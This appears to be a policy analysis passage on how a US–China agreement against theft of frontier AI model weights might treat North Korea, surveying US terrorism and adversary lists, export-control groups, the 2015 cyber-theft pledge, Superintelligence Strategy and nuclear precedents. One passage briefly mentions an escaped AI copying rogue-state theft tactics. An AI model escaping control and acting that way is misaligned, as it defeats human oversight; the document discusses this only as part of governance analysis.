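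The United States and China disagree even about which private groups are terrorists. In 2020 the United States removed the East Turkestan Islamic Movement, a Uyghur militant group, from one of its terrorism lists, saying there had been no credible evidence for over a decade that the group still existed. China continues to treat it as a serious threat. An agreement that used the word "terrorist" would therefore need a shared list or definition to handle even the easiest cases, and it still wouldn't cover North Korean theft.

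### How a government gets on the US sponsor list

American law officially links North Korea to terrorism through the list of state sponsors. Three statutes, which restrict foreign aid, arms sales and exports respectively, let the Secretary of State list a government that has "repeatedly provided support for acts of international terrorism". None of them defines "international terrorism", according to the Congressional Research Service briefing *State Sponsors of Acts of International Terrorism* (2021). The definition that requires violence comes from a separate law on annual reports.

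A US president can remove a government from the list of state sponsors of terrorism in two ways. One is to certify to Congress that the government's leadership and policies have fundamentally changed, that it does not support terrorism and that it has promised not to in future. The other, which requires no change of leadership, is to certify that the government has not supported terrorism for the past six months and has made the same promise, and then wait 45 days.

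The United States first listed North Korea as a state sponsor of terrorism in January 1988, two months after a bomb destroyed Korean Air flight 858 and killed all 115 people on board. For years afterwards, the State Department acknowledged that it knew of no later terrorist act by the country. It kept North Korea on the list because Pyongyang was sheltering members of the Japanese Red Army who had hijacked an airliner in 1970, and had not accounted for Japanese citizens its agents had abducted in the 1970s and 1980s.

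Those complaints were still largely unresolved when the Bush administration removed North Korea from the list in October 2008. The official reason, according to the US State Department's *Country Report on Terrorism 2022*, was that a thorough review found that the country met the legal conditions. The Congressional Research Service's *North Korea Back on the State Sponsors of Terrorism List* (2015) describes the decision as mainly diplomatic. Removal was part of a 2007 deal under which North Korea would disable its nuclear installations, and President Bush notified Congress of the planned removal in June 2008, on the same day that Pyongyang handed over a declaration of its nuclear work. Both accounts can be true, because the six-month test is easy enough to pass that a president who wants to take a government off the list can often do so.

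Over the next nine years, US officials had to decide several times what would put North Korea back on the list of state sponsors of terrorism. In 2010 an international investigation led by South Korea concluded that a North Korean submarine had sunk the warship *Cheonan*, killing 46 sailors. The State Department called this a violation of the Korean armistice but not terrorism, because one state's military had attacked another's. It similarly said that North Korea's nuclear and missile tests broke Security Council resolutions but did not meet the legal definition of terrorism.

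The 2014 hacking of Sony Pictures is the closest precedent for the theft of model weights. The attackers disabled the company's computers, destroyed data and published internal emails. Anonymous messages later threatened attacks like those of 11 September 2001 on cinemas showing *The Interview*, a comedy about killing Kim Jong Un. The FBI blamed North Korea, which denied involvement. President Obama called the hack "cyber-vandalism", and his administration imposed new sanctions but left North Korea off the US list of state sponsors of terrorism. The Congressional Research Service found that, as of January 2015, no cyber incident directed at the United States had ever been used to justify putting a country on that list.

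The same briefing says that the statutes are vague enough that a Secretary of State could perhaps count a cyberattack as terrorism, but that Congress seems to have had physical violence in mind and so might have to change the law. It warns that a wider definition could lead to calls for listing other governments. Its example is China, because the Justice Department had charged five Chinese military officers in May 2014 with hacking American companies to steal commercial secrets. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to treat weight theft as terrorism, because the change would give Washington a new charge against North Korea but would also give critics of China a reason to demand that it get the same label.

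The United States put North Korea back on its list of state sponsors of terrorism in November 2017. That February, attackers had killed Kim Jong Un's half-brother, Kim Jong Nam, with a nerve agent at Kuala Lumpur airport. President Trump referred to that killing and to the death of Otto Warmbier, according to NK News' *North Korea relisted as a state sponsor of terrorism*. The US State Department's *Country Reports on Terrorism 2017* (2018) bases the formal finding on assassinations on foreign soil, which it links to a wider pattern of dangerous behaviour that included nuclear and missile tests. The finding does not mention theft, although investigators already suspected North Korea of taking $81 million from Bangladesh's central bank in 2016.

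North Korea, Iran and Cuba are the only countries still on the US list of state sponsors of terrorism, after the United States removed Syria on 24 August 2026 (Watkins, 2026, *US removes Syria from terrorism sponsor list after 47 years*). In May, the US State Department (2026) also certified that North Korea, Cuba, Iran and Venezuela were not cooperating fully with American efforts against terrorism. That certification is made under a separate section of the arms export law and does not require evidence that a government supported an attack.

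### Why a sponsor is not a terrorist group

A government is put on the sponsor list for supporting acts of terrorism. Listing does not make it a terrorist organisation, which is a different category with different consequences. Washington therefore had to take two decisions on Syria in August, as VOA's *Syria No Longer Designated State Sponsor of Terrorism* (2026) reported. It removed the Syrian government from the sponsor list, and it separately lifted the terrorist designation of Hay'at Tahrir al-Sham, the armed group that had led the overthrow of Bashar al-Assad.

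The distinction between state sponsors of terrorism and terrorist organisations is not strict. The Christian Science Monitor's *Countries called terrorism 'sponsors' by US* quotes State Department wording from the late 1990s under which a government could support terrorism "by engaging in terrorist activity" itself. North Korea's listings fit that description, since they were based on a bombing and assassinations that Washington blamed on North Korean agents. In 2019 the United States went further and designated Iran's Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces, as a foreign terrorist organisation. It could try to do the same with North Korea's Reconnaissance General Bureau. The law would require a finding that the bureau engages in terrorist activity or terrorism, or has the capability and intent to do so, and the assassination of Kim Jong Nam would be much better evidence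 for that than file theft on any scale.

The United States has so far preferred sanctions that name North Korea. On 28 October the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) announced sanctions on a new group accused of helping the country's IT workers defraud American businesses. *North Korea Designations; Democratic Republic of the Congo-related Designations* (2026) lists them under North Korea and links to a press release that describes the scheme as fraud, a description that would also fit a worker who copied an AI model.

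The listing also does little to help a company whose model weights are stolen. Foreign governments are normally immune from lawsuits in American courts. A listed state sponsor of terrorism loses part of that immunity, which is how the Warmbier family could sue North Korea. But the exception covers only personal injury or death caused by acts such as torture, hostage-taking or extrajudicial killing, so an AI developer could not use it to claim the value of a stolen model.

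Under the arms export statute, support for terrorism includes willfully helping an individual or group to acquire chemical, biological or radiological weapons. If North Korea knowingly gave a militant group a stolen model to help it make a biological weapon, the transfer could count as support for terrorism, even if the group never carried out an attack. Keeping the model for North Korea's own weapons laboratories would not count under this provision, because it covers help given to individuals and groups.

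China has little reason to accept an AI agreement that refers to the US list of state sponsors of terrorism, because the United States could then change China's obligations without asking China. The Secretary of State decides which countries are on the list, and American politics affects those decisions. The United States removed Cuba in 2015 and put it back in 2021. President Biden moved to take it off again in January 2025, and President Trump reversed that within a week. According to an article listed on Just Security's *state sponsor of terrorism* page, Cuba does not sponsor terrorism and its place on the list reflects changing US policy. China has repeatedly called for Cuba's removal.

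### From "backlash states" to "states of concern"

Unlike "state sponsor of terrorism", "rogue state" comes from speeches and policy papers. Ronald Reagan spoke of "outlaw states" in 1985. The idea became a doctrine in 1994, when Anthony Lake, President Clinton's national security adviser, published "Confronting Backlash States" in *Foreign Affairs*. Lake named Cuba, North Korea, Iran, Iraq and Libya. He wrote that small cliques ruled these countries by coercion, suppressed human rights, promoted radical ideologies and in most cases sought weapons of mass destruction. He argued that the countries had chosen to stay outside the "family of nations", and that the United States had a special responsibility to contain them and perhaps eventually transform them.

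Lake's list only partly matched that description. Robert Litwak, a former official on Clinton's National Security Council, pointed out in *Rogue States and U.S. Foreign Policy* (2000) that it left out Syria, which was on the terrorism list and had chemical weapons. The United States was then trying to broker peace between Syria and Israel. Cuba posed no comparable weapons threat but was included, largely because of American domestic politics. Litwak also thought the label made diplomacy harder, because a president who has called a government an outlaw has trouble defending a deal with it.

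The Clinton administration faced that difficulty with North Korea. In June 2000, a few days after the leaders of the two Koreas held their first summit, the United States eased some of its sanctions on the North. The same day, Secretary of State Madeleine Albright said in a radio interview that the United States would now use the term "states of concern" instead of "rogue states". A State Department spokesman explained that the countries were evolving in different ways and that the old category was no longer useful. Albright visited Pyongyang that October. North Korea had not given up its missiles or accounted for the abductions, so the new name mostly reflected a change in American diplomacy.

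President George W. Bush's administration went back to "rogue" in 2001, and its National Security Strategy of 2002 contains the closest thing to an official definition. It describes rogue states as brutalising their own people, disregarding international law and breaking treaties, seeking weapons of mass destruction, sponsoring terrorism, and hating the United States and what it stands for. A court could examine whether a government had broken a treaty but would struggle to decide whether it hated the United States. The strategy also does not specify how many of these traits a country must have to count as a rogue state.

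President Trump's 2017 National Security Strategy separated "the rogue states of Iran and North Korea" from the "revisionist powers" China and Russia. This distinction would be convenient for an AI agreement because it puts China and North Korea in different groups. Secretary of State Marco Rubio used the same distinction in a January 2025 interview, when he spoke of rogue states like Iran and North Korea. North Korea's foreign ministry replied that the United States was the most depraved state in the world.

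Recent American strategy documents have been less consistent. The National Security Strategy of December 2025 does not mention North Korea. The National Defense Strategy of January 2026 describes it as a direct military threat to South Korea and Japan, with nuclear forces that can also endanger the United States. It calls for South Korea to take the main responsibility for deterring the North. If a drafter defined "rogue state" by reference to the latest American strategy, North Korea's status would depend on which of these documents the drafter used.

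### What can be said for "rogue"

The label "rogue" expresses the judgment that North Korea will break a rule whenever it benefits from doing so. It has lasted partly because it describes something real. North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985, announced its withdrawal in 2003, and has tested six nuclear weapons, all but the first in defiance of binding Security Council resolutions. Its agents have killed people in other countries, and its hackers have robbed banks. That record is a good reason to distrust the government, and a developer would be right to consider it when deciding how much to spend on security.

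As a legal category, though, "rogue state" is nearly useless, because Washington has never published a test that others could apply. The Pakistani scientist Abdul Qadeer Khan's network supplied nuclear technology to three of the countries on Lake's list, but because the United States needed Pakistani help in Afghanistan, it did not put Pakistan in the same category. Libya lost the label after it gave up its weapons programmes in 2003, even though Muammar Gaddafi remained in power. There were good diplomatic reasons for both decisions, but a treaty partner could not have predicted either from the definition.

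Treaties can single out a class of disfavoured states if they state a factual test, but the term "rogue state" has none. The UN Charter has such a test in its clauses about "enemy states", which it defines as any state that was an enemy of a Charter signatory during the Second World War. Those clauses are obsolete, and most governments would like to delete them, but anyone can work out that they meant Germany, Japan and their allies.

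Beijing has long objected to this kind of language. After President Bush put North Korea, Iran and Iraq in an "axis of evil" in January 2002, China's foreign ministry replied that it did not favour such words in international relations. Around the same time, Chinese arms control officials, particularly Sha Zukang, argued that Washington was using the missile threat from "so-called" rogue states as a pretext for defences that would also weaken China's deterrent. Beijing therefore has its own reason to resist the term, because it saw an American policy that named North Korea as really being about China.

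More broadly, China opposes unilateral sanctions that have no basis in international law and no authorisation from the Security Council. It might accept a clause based on Security Council decisions, since it has voted for UN sanctions on North Korea. But its position rules out a clause that simply adopts Washington's view of which states are rogue.

### The "foreign adversary" list

American law does have something like a list of hostile governments. In May 2019 President Trump signed an executive order on the security of communications technology that defined a foreign adversary as a foreign government or non-government person engaged in a "long-term pattern or serious instances of conduct significantly adverse" to American national security or the safety of Americans. In January 2021 the Commerce Department named six foreign adversaries: China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and the regime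 of Nicolás Maduro in Venezuela.

This is better drafting than "rogue state" because it has a definition, an official who applies it and a published result. Findings under the rule are solely for the purposes of the order and the regulations under it, so an adversary under this rule is not automatically one under every other law. Commerce uses the rule to block or restrict technology that Americans might buy. In 2024 it banned the Russian company Kaspersky from selling antivirus software in the United States, and in January 2025 it restricted Chinese and Russian technology in connected cars. Weight theft moves technology in the other direction, from an American company to a foreign government, so the rule itself would not stop it.

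However, similar categories now appear in other American laws and regulations. The Justice Department's 2025 rule on sending sensitive personal data abroad names the same six countries and calls them "countries of concern", a phrase very close to Albright's. The 2024 law requiring the sale of TikTok applies to four "foreign adversary" countries: China, Iran, North Korea and Russia. An American official asked to list the governments that must never obtain a frontier model would probably start from one of these lists.

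That starting point would not work for an agreement with Beijing, because a promise to keep models from foreign adversaries would require China to help keep them from itself. No Chinese government could sign it, even if its negotiators were willing to name North Korea.

Writing "any foreign adversary other than a party to this agreement" would exclude China but still cover Russia, Iran, Cuba and Venezuela along with North Korea. Beijing would be agreeing to an American list of adversaries made up of its own friends and partners, including Russia, whose president had just signed a declaration with Xi and Trump in Shenzhen. Washington would also still control the list. If the Commerce Department later added a country that China valued, Beijing would have to accept the addition or argue that the agreement had changed without its consent.

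Letting each government keep its own list would be fairer but less useful. The United States could list North Korea while China left it out. American agencies would then treat a North Korean break-in as covered, but Chinese agencies would have no duty to help, much as if there were no agreement. China could also list American partners and ask for help against them. A Chinese official could make the definition in the 2019 order fit the United States or Japan just by replacing "United States" with "China".

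The category also creates a political problem. An American president who concludes an AI agreement with China has to explain why an adversary can be trusted to keep it. The executive order does not prohibit such an agreement, and Washington made many with the Soviet Union. But critics in Congress would note that US law puts China in the same category as North Korea, whose thefts the agreement would be meant to stop. The State Department's 2026 report on human trafficking also grouped the two, placing North Korea in its lowest tier for the 24th year running, alongside China, Russia, Iran and Cuba, according to The Korea Times' *N. Korea slams US human trafficking report as grave provocation* (2026). A list based on what Washington sees as general bad conduct will often include both countries.

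### Export-control country groups

The Commerce Department's export regulations sort countries into groups that help determine whether an American company needs a licence to send something abroad. Group D contains countries that raise particular concerns, with subgroups for national security, nuclear weapons, chemical and biological weapons, missiles and US arms embargoes. China and North Korea are both in the arms embargo subgroup, D:5. Group E is smaller and stricter, and its subgroup for countries that support terrorism, E:1, includes North Korea but not China.

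| US list | What it is for | North Korea | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| State sponsors of terrorism | Restricting aid, arms and exports to governments that repeatedly support terrorism | Yes | No |
| Not cooperating fully against terrorism | Restricting arms sales | Yes | No |
| Foreign adversaries | Blocking risky foreign technology in the US market | Yes | Yes |
| Country Group D:5 | Marking countries under a US arms embargo | Yes | Yes |
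| Country Group E:1 | Marking supporters of terrorism for export licensing | Yes | No |
| Tier 3 of the trafficking report | Marking the weakest efforts against human trafficking | Yes | Yes |

Group E:1 therefore avoids the most embarrassing feature of the adversary list. But it is another American terrorism category, and it doesn't always change when the sponsor list does. The Congressional Research Service reported that after North Korea came off the sponsor list in 2008, Commerce still treated it as a supporter of terrorism when considering export licences. Syria's removal has caused a similar delay. The law firm Steptoe noted in *US Rescinds Syria's State Sponsor of Terrorism Designation* that some changes to the export regulations were still to come. A foreign government relying on "the US terrorism list" would need to know which list was meant and as of what date.

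The country groups also regulate transfers that a company wants to make, for which it can seek an export licence. Placing a country in a stricter group does nothing directly to stop hackers from stealing a model, but it can make it illegal for an American company to sell them the chips or services they need to run it.

The United States has applied these groups to model weights once, in the export rule of January 2025. The rule put China and North Korea together in its most restricted tier because both were under US arms embargoes. That grouping suited a rule meant to keep American models away from China, but it would make no sense in an agreement that needs China's help to keep them from North Korea.

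In practice, American officials distinguish between China and North Korea. Since January 2026 the Commerce Department has considered applications to sell Nvidia's H200 chips to China case by case, while no administration would consider selling them to North Korea. But a clause that referred to the arms embargo group or the adversary list would treat the two countries alike.

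## What a pact between rival states asks of its members

In a rival-state pact, competing powers accept the same limits in return for each other's restraint. Negotiators could also drop the labels and treat North Korea as one more rival power, since it has nuclear weapons and capable hackers, and Washington has signed agreements with other governments that have both. However, North Korea is a poor candidate for a pact on model weights, because it has no weights worth stealing and other countries have few punishments left to threaten it with. Paying it to comply is a better idea, but its record on nuclear weapons suggests that its compliance would be hard to verify.

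### Why rivals keep a bargain

Governments that distrust each other can still keep an agreement for decades. In the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union limited their defences against each other's nuclear missiles. Both wanted their own missiles to remain a credible threat. Either could have answered cheating by building more of them, both saved the cost of that race, and both could look for forbidden sites by satellite. The treaty lasted thirty years. It met four conditions:

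1. Each side has something to protect of the kind that the pact covers.
2. Each side can punish the other for cheating.
3. Each side does better when both hold back than when neither does.
4. Each side can find out in time whether the other is cheating.

For a pact against theft, these conditions can be written as an inequality. Let T be what a government would gain from one theft, R the value it gets from the other side's restraint, and S the harm it would suffer from any further punishment. Suppose the other side has a chance p of detecting the theft and identifying the thief, and would then end the pact. Stealing is worthwhile whenever T is greater than p × (R + S). A government with nothing to protect has an R close to zero, so only the fear of punishment would deter it.

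Even the United States and China meet the conditions only partly. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) point out in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* that Chinese companies publish almost all their models. An American promise not to steal Chinese weights is therefore worth less to Beijing than a Chinese promise not to steal American weights is to Washington. MacCarthy and Schonander advise against any bargain in which one side holds back because the other does. They prefer "parallel" action, in which each government adopts a safeguard for its own reasons. That could work for guarding weights, since a developer has good reason to protect its model whatever its competitors do, but it would not stop one government's spies from stealing from the other. In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, Lonergan (2026) classes the steps agreed in 2026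 as confidence-building measures rather than arms control because they have no means of verification or enforcement.

### The 2015 promise on commercial hacking

The two countries have made an agreement about theft before, when Xi visited President Barack Obama in September 2015. According to the White House's *FACT SHEET* (2015) on the visit, neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property", including trade secrets, with the intent of giving companies or commercial sectors a competitive advantage. The agreement was not a treaty, and Obama called it a "common understanding" at a news conference, according to the transcript that the Obama administration (2015) published.

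Almost every phrase narrows the promise. "Conduct or knowingly support" leaves out private hackers whom a government merely fails to stop. "Cyber-enabled" leaves out theft that relies on people rather than hacking. In 2021 a US jury convicted Xu Yanjun, a Chinese intelligence officer, of plotting to obtain jet-engine secrets, partly by inviting an American company's engineer to China, and a promise about hacking doesn't clearly cover that. The promise also covers only theft meant to give companies an advantage, which leaves out ordinary spying. Earlier in 2015 US officials had discovered that hackers had taken records on about 21.5 million people from the federal personnel agency. They blamed China, but the records were useful to spies, not companies, so the promise wouldn't have prohibited the theft.

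Under this wording, a Chinese agency would break the promise if it stole model weights for a Chinese company, but probably not if it stole them for the army. FireEye's *Redline Drawn* (2016), a study by an American security company, describes the same difficulty with navigation technology, which has both military and commercial uses, so an investigator has to know what the thief did with the data. A frontier model has far more uses. North Korea could sign the 2015 text and hardly change its behaviour, because its hackers steal for the state, not to help North Korean companies compete.

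A less famous part of the fact sheet fits North Korea better. The two governments agreed to cooperate, as far as their laws allowed, with requests to investigate cybercrime and to reduce malicious activity "emanating from their territory". This wording applies regardless of who the hackers are or whom they work for, so it could cover North Koreans operating from a Chinese city. The governments also agreed to set up a hotline and hold a high-level dialogue twice a year, but neither gained any right of inspection.

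### Why Chinese intrusions fell

To see whether the promise had changed anything, FireEye counted successful break-ins by 72 groups that it believed to be in China or to serve Chinese interests. It found 262 between early 2013 and mid-2016, including 182 on American networks. The monthly figure fell from more than 70 in April 2014 to fewer than five in May 2016, according to FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016). Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016) reported that China appeared to be keeping its word.

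But the decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the promise. FireEye gives three main causes. Xi was bringing military hacking under central control while an anti-corruption campaign discouraged officers from using state resources for private jobs. Security companies had exposed Chinese operations in detail, starting with FireEye's own 2013 report on an army unit. And the United States had charged five Chinese officers in May 2014, then threatened sanctions shortly before Xi's visit. Intrusions dropped further just before the visit, and FireEye thought Beijing might have arranged this drop to avoid bad publicity. Kevin Mandia, the company's chief executive, said all these causes had contributed, according to NDTV. NDTV also quoted an Obama administration official who was not yet ready to say that China was fully complying.

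The count is limited because FireEye mostly sees its customers' networks, and more careful intruders are less likely to appear in its data. Some of the fall could therefore be better hiding. FireEye is unlikely to have invented the decline to help its business, which is selling protection against hackers. IBTimes UK's *Decline in Chinese hacking causes cybersecurity firm FireEye to slash jobs* reported that the company cut jobs and lowered its 2016 revenue forecast from at least $780 million to at most $728 million. A company with poor sales might welcome an outside cause to blame, but a false claim that hacking had declined would have been unlikely to attract customers.

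Some groups also kept breaking into companies. In April and May 2016, three groups broke into four companies that made semiconductors or the chemicals used to produce them, though FireEye did not see any data being taken. Another group spent months inside an American technology company's network and began collecting files on navigation software.

In November 2017, US prosecutors charged three people at a Chinese security firm with hacking companies that included Siemens and the navigation company Trimble, where the theft allegedly took place in early 2016. The indictment did not accuse the Chinese government, so a conviction would not have proved that China had broken its 2015 promise. In December 2018, prosecutors charged two men with a long hacking campaign against more than 45 technology companies and said that they had worked with China's Ministry of State Security. The US government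 said that this violated the promise, and China denied the accusation. Neither man has stood trial. The dialogue meant to handle such disputes met under a new name in October 2017 and then lapsed.

The 2015 promise probably helped for a while, but the threat of punishment seems to have helped more. Obama said at the news conference that the United States did not engage in cyber espionage for commercial gain, so by its own account it gave up nothing. China's main reward was avoiding sanctions. The commitment is therefore a weak example of mutual restraint and a worrying precedent for dealing with North Korea, which is already under heavy sanctions.

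### North Korea as one more rival

There is a reasonable case for bargaining with North Korea as with any other rival. A treaty binds only the states that accept it, so a pact without North Korea places no duty on it. Its government also responds to threats. It has not started another full-scale war since the armistice of 1953, although it has attacked South Korean ships and soldiers. Its nuclear weapons make using force against it very dangerous, and the same danger was a good reason to negotiate with the Soviet Union. Because its hackers do so much damage, a promise that they will hold back would be worth having.

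A mutual promise not to steal models would offer North Korea little, because it is not known to have trained a frontier model. In August the South Korean security firm Genians reported that Kimsuky, a North Korean hacking group, had set up Ollama, GPT4All and Msty, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *North Korean Hacking Group Builds AI Tools for Cyberattacks, Report Says* (2026). These are ready-made tools for running models on one's own computers, and people mostly use them with published weights, so an American or Chinese spy would find little there to copy. Washington could instead promise to stay out of other targets, such as North Korean military networks, but it would be very reluctant to stop watching a hostile country's nuclear forces.

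Theft, meanwhile, pays well. Around 29 October, hackers took more than $6 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, and the FBI blamed North Korea that Saturday (Radcliffe, 2026, *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft*). Ari Redbord of TRM Labs, a firm that traces cryptocurrency, said that North Korea had stolen roughly as much in one evening as in the previous six years (Constantin, 2026, *North Korean hackers used AI in crypto heists record $6bn Binance theft*). South Korea's central bank estimates the North's national income at around $30 billion a year, so the stolen funds were worth about a fifth of that before laundering costs.

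Security experts suspect, but have not confirmed, that the hackers used AI to study targets and deceive employees. If so, a stronger model without safeguards would help them steal more. Investigators believe the hackers reached Binance through a software engineer's laptop, and one common trick is to offer engineers fake job interviews and persuade them to install malicious code, Constantin writes. This method is not specific to cryptocurrency. Technology companies are already a favourite target, according to *North Korea accounts for almost half of all attacks against tech industry* (Collins, 2026).

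Other governments have few new ways to punish North Korea. *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (Greig, 2026) reports that US agencies asked exchanges and other cryptocurrency companies to block transactions from the thieves' addresses after the theft. This may reduce what the thieves can spend, but at worst they keep less of the money. Hacking back also has limits. In January 2022 a single American, angry that North Korean hackers had targeted him, repeatedly knocked the country's internet offline from his home, but this made little difference because very few North Koreans use the internet. China, which accounts for nearly all of North Korea's trade, could do much more if it chose to.

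Stolen weights would be harder to check for than stolen money. Binance noticed its loss, and investigators could follow the coins on public ledgers, but a copied model leaves no public trail. In the earlier sum, North Korea has a large T, an R near zero and a small S. The chance of catching it is also lower than in the Binance theft. North Korea can hurt the other parties but would gain almost nothing from their restraint.

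### Deterrence for rivals, denial for "rogue actors"

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) bases its whole plan on a similar distinction. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. They expect the great powers to deter each other from racing to superintelligence, AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Rivals would sabotage a state that got close, using anything from covert hacking to missile strikes on its data centres. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

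This kind of deterrence constrains what a rival intends to do. Hendrycks and his co-authors argue that "rogue actors" are less predictable, so other states must limit these actors' capabilities by controlling chips, securing weights and putting safeguards on public models. They define rogue actors as "terrorist groups and small pariah states", which clearly includes North Korea. Elsewhere they mention North Korea's thefts as an example of rogue state tactics an escaped AI might copy.

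The rest of their argument about rogue actors, however, is mostly about terrorists. They consider it implausible to protect weights against superpowers, partly because companies would have to remove many of their best foreign researchers, so they recommend defences that would stop well-resourced terrorists and ideological insiders. A planned North Korean operation, in RAND's category OC4, is stronger than either. They therefore count North Korea among those who must never get the weights, but propose a level of security that its hackers might well defeat.

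North Korea also seems fairly predictable, so unpredictability is a doubtful reason for grouping it with terrorists. Its hackers steal money whenever they can, and its leaders usually stop short of anything likely to start a war. A better reason is that it has no large AI project for a rival to sabotage, so the plan's central threat has no target there.

The plan also does not prohibit rivals from stealing each other's weights. Hendrycks and colleagues give an example ladder of escalation that superpowers might use to restrain each other, and it includes weight theft and covert attacks on training runs. They still want rivals to cooperate against rogue actors, and point out that Washington worked with Moscow and Beijing on nuclear, chemical and biological arms out of self-preservation. Together, these positions would mean that the United States and China kept weights from North Korea while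 continuing to steal them from each other. Such a deal is conceivable, but each stolen copy would give North Korean hackers another target.

### A draft treaty open to everyone

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) take the opposite approach and want every country to join. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose leaders believe that superintelligence built with current methods would kill everyone. Their draft would restrict the training and research that lead towards superintelligence. The United States and China would be the first members of the executive council, and the coalition would then expand to as many countries as possible. Scher and colleagues expect most governments to join once they understand the danger. Reluctant governments could receive security and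 access to AI infrastructure, or face sanctions.

The draft has no class of rogue or pariah states, so North Korea would be either a party or an outsider. Scher and colleagues name two threats to their agreement: countries that stay outside it and secret state projects in countries that have joined. North Korea has been an example of both with its nuclear programme.

A party would have to open a suspected site within 24 hours of the council's call for an inspection. That is a lot to ask of North Korea, which has expelled inspectors before. The draft would also do little about a stolen model. It prohibits groups of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s outside monitored facilities. A server with eight H200s has about half that computing power and can load a trillion-weight model, so North Korea could join, obey the limit and still run a stolen model. This is because the draft is meant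 to stop the training of more powerful models, not the copying of existing ones.

### North Korea in the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The best alternative to a pact between rivals is to make North Korea a party and pay it to comply. Governments have tried this with its nuclear programme. North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in December 1985, when the Soviet Union was offering it power reactors. The treaty gave North Korea 18 months to conclude an inspection agreement, but North Korea took more than six years. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency arrived in 1992 and found from samples that North Korea had extracted plutonium more often than it had declared. The agency then demanded access to two more sites, based on intelligence from member states.

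In March 1993 North Korea gave notice that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which requires three months' warning. It suspended the notice one day before it took effect. In January 2003 it announced that it was leaving and argued that it needed to wait only one more day. The other members have never formally settled whether the withdrawal was valid.

Membership helped expose the programme, though it did not stop it. Without the treaty, the inspectors would have had no right to take the samples that contradicted North Korea's declaration. The treaty also gave other governments a specific breach to complain about instead of only suspicions.

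### The 1994 Agreed Framework

The crisis of 1993 and 1994 led to the Agreed Framework, which the United States and North Korea signed in October 1994. North Korea would stop producing plutonium in return for energy and better relations. An American-led consortium would build two reactors of a type less suited to making bombs.

| Promise | What had happened by the end of 2002 |
|---|---|
| North Korea freezes its plutonium reactors and reprocessing plant | Inspectors confirmed the freeze for eight years, until North Korea ended it in December 2002 |
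| North Korea takes steps to carry out a 1992 declaration with South Korea, which bans uranium enrichment | North Korea had secretly bought enrichment equipment |
| The consortium supplies two reactors, with 2003 as the target date | Builders poured the first concrete in August 2002 |
| The United States arranges 500,000 tons of heavy fuel oil a year | Shipments arrived, often late, until the consortium suspended them in November 2002 |
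| Both sides reduce barriers to trade and move towards diplomatic relations | Washington eased some sanctions in 2000, but neither side opened an embassy |

In October 2002 an American envoy confronted North Korean officials with evidence of uranium enrichment. The Americans said the officials admitted it, but North Korea later denied that they had. The 1994 Agreed Framework collapsed within three months.

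According to one account, North Korea cheated from early on and would have built a bomb anyway. The evidence for the cheating is strong. Pakistan's president later wrote that Abdul Qadeer Khan had supplied North Korea with centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. In 2010 North Korea showed the American scientist Siegfried Hecker a plant that it said contained 2,000 of them.

In a rival account, Washington bears more of the blame. Republicans who disliked the deal won control of Congress weeks after it was signed, the reactors fell years behind schedule, and President Bush gave his "axis of evil" speech. Some of Bush's officials wanted to end the agreement. One of them, John Bolton, later called the enrichment intelligence "the hammer I had been looking for". North Korea's defenders add that the framework did not name enrichment and covered it only by referring to the 1992 declaration.

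Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos nuclear laboratory, accepts that North Korea was hedging but thinks Washington made a bad choice in 2002. His view seems the most convincing. The enrichment programme was real, but a US intelligence official told the Senate in 2007 that there was only moderate confidence that it had continued at production scale. The plutonium was an immediate danger. Once the freeze ended, North Korea reprocessed about 8,000 stored fuel rods and tested a plutonium bomb in 2006. The deal had held back plutonium production, the faster route to a weapon, for eight years at a modest cost.

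### Paying for restraint on model theft

A similar offer on AI would give North Korea something to lose, which it lacks as a rival, and would not require its government to accept an insulting label. The promise could be limited to not stealing model weights, because North Korea would lose much less by giving that up than by giving up cryptocurrency theft. Payment could come in stages, each depending on good behaviour since the last.

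The paying governments could rarely check a promise not to steal model weights, because weight theft resembles the hidden centrifuges much more than the frozen reactor. Inspectors could put seals and cameras on the reactor at Yongbyon, and satellites could photograph steam from its cooling tower. A stolen model could run on one server in any building with electricity. Developers could watch for break-ins, but a month with no detected break-ins would not show whether the hackers had stopped or had only become better at hiding.

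The price would also be higher than in 1994. Planners expected the two reactors to cost about $4.6 billion in 1990s dollars, spread over many years, and North Korean hackers have since stolen more than a year's share of that in one evening. If better AI helps them steal on that scale again, a modest payment won't be enough to deter them. Other governments with skilled hackers might also notice that theft had earned North Korea an offer.

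Any such deal with North Korea would have to be separate from a US–China agreement. If the two countries share advice on how to secure model weights, North Korea as a full member would learn about the defenses its hackers want to get past. A separate agreement could leave that information out and contain only a promise, a reward and a way to withdraw the reward. But the Security Council would first have to relax its sanctions to allow the most attractive rewards, such as fuel and trade.

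## What China's alliance with North Korea lets Beijing sign

The United States and China could sign an agreement on weight theft without North Korea. China's defence treaty with North Korea is a weak obstacle to signing a rule that covers North Korean hackers. Beijing's difficulty is mainly political, and how serious it is depends on whether China has to name North Korea in the text, accept a general rule that covers it, or arrest North Koreans on Chinese soil.

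### The treaty of 1961

Zhou Enlai and Kim Il Sung, then the two countries' premiers, signed the treaty in Beijing on 11 July 1961. Only the Chinese and Korean texts are authoritative, but "The World and Japan" Database's *Treaty of Friendship, Co-operation and Mutual Assistance* (1961) reproduces an English translation from *Peking Review*. Five of the seven articles matter for an AI agreement.

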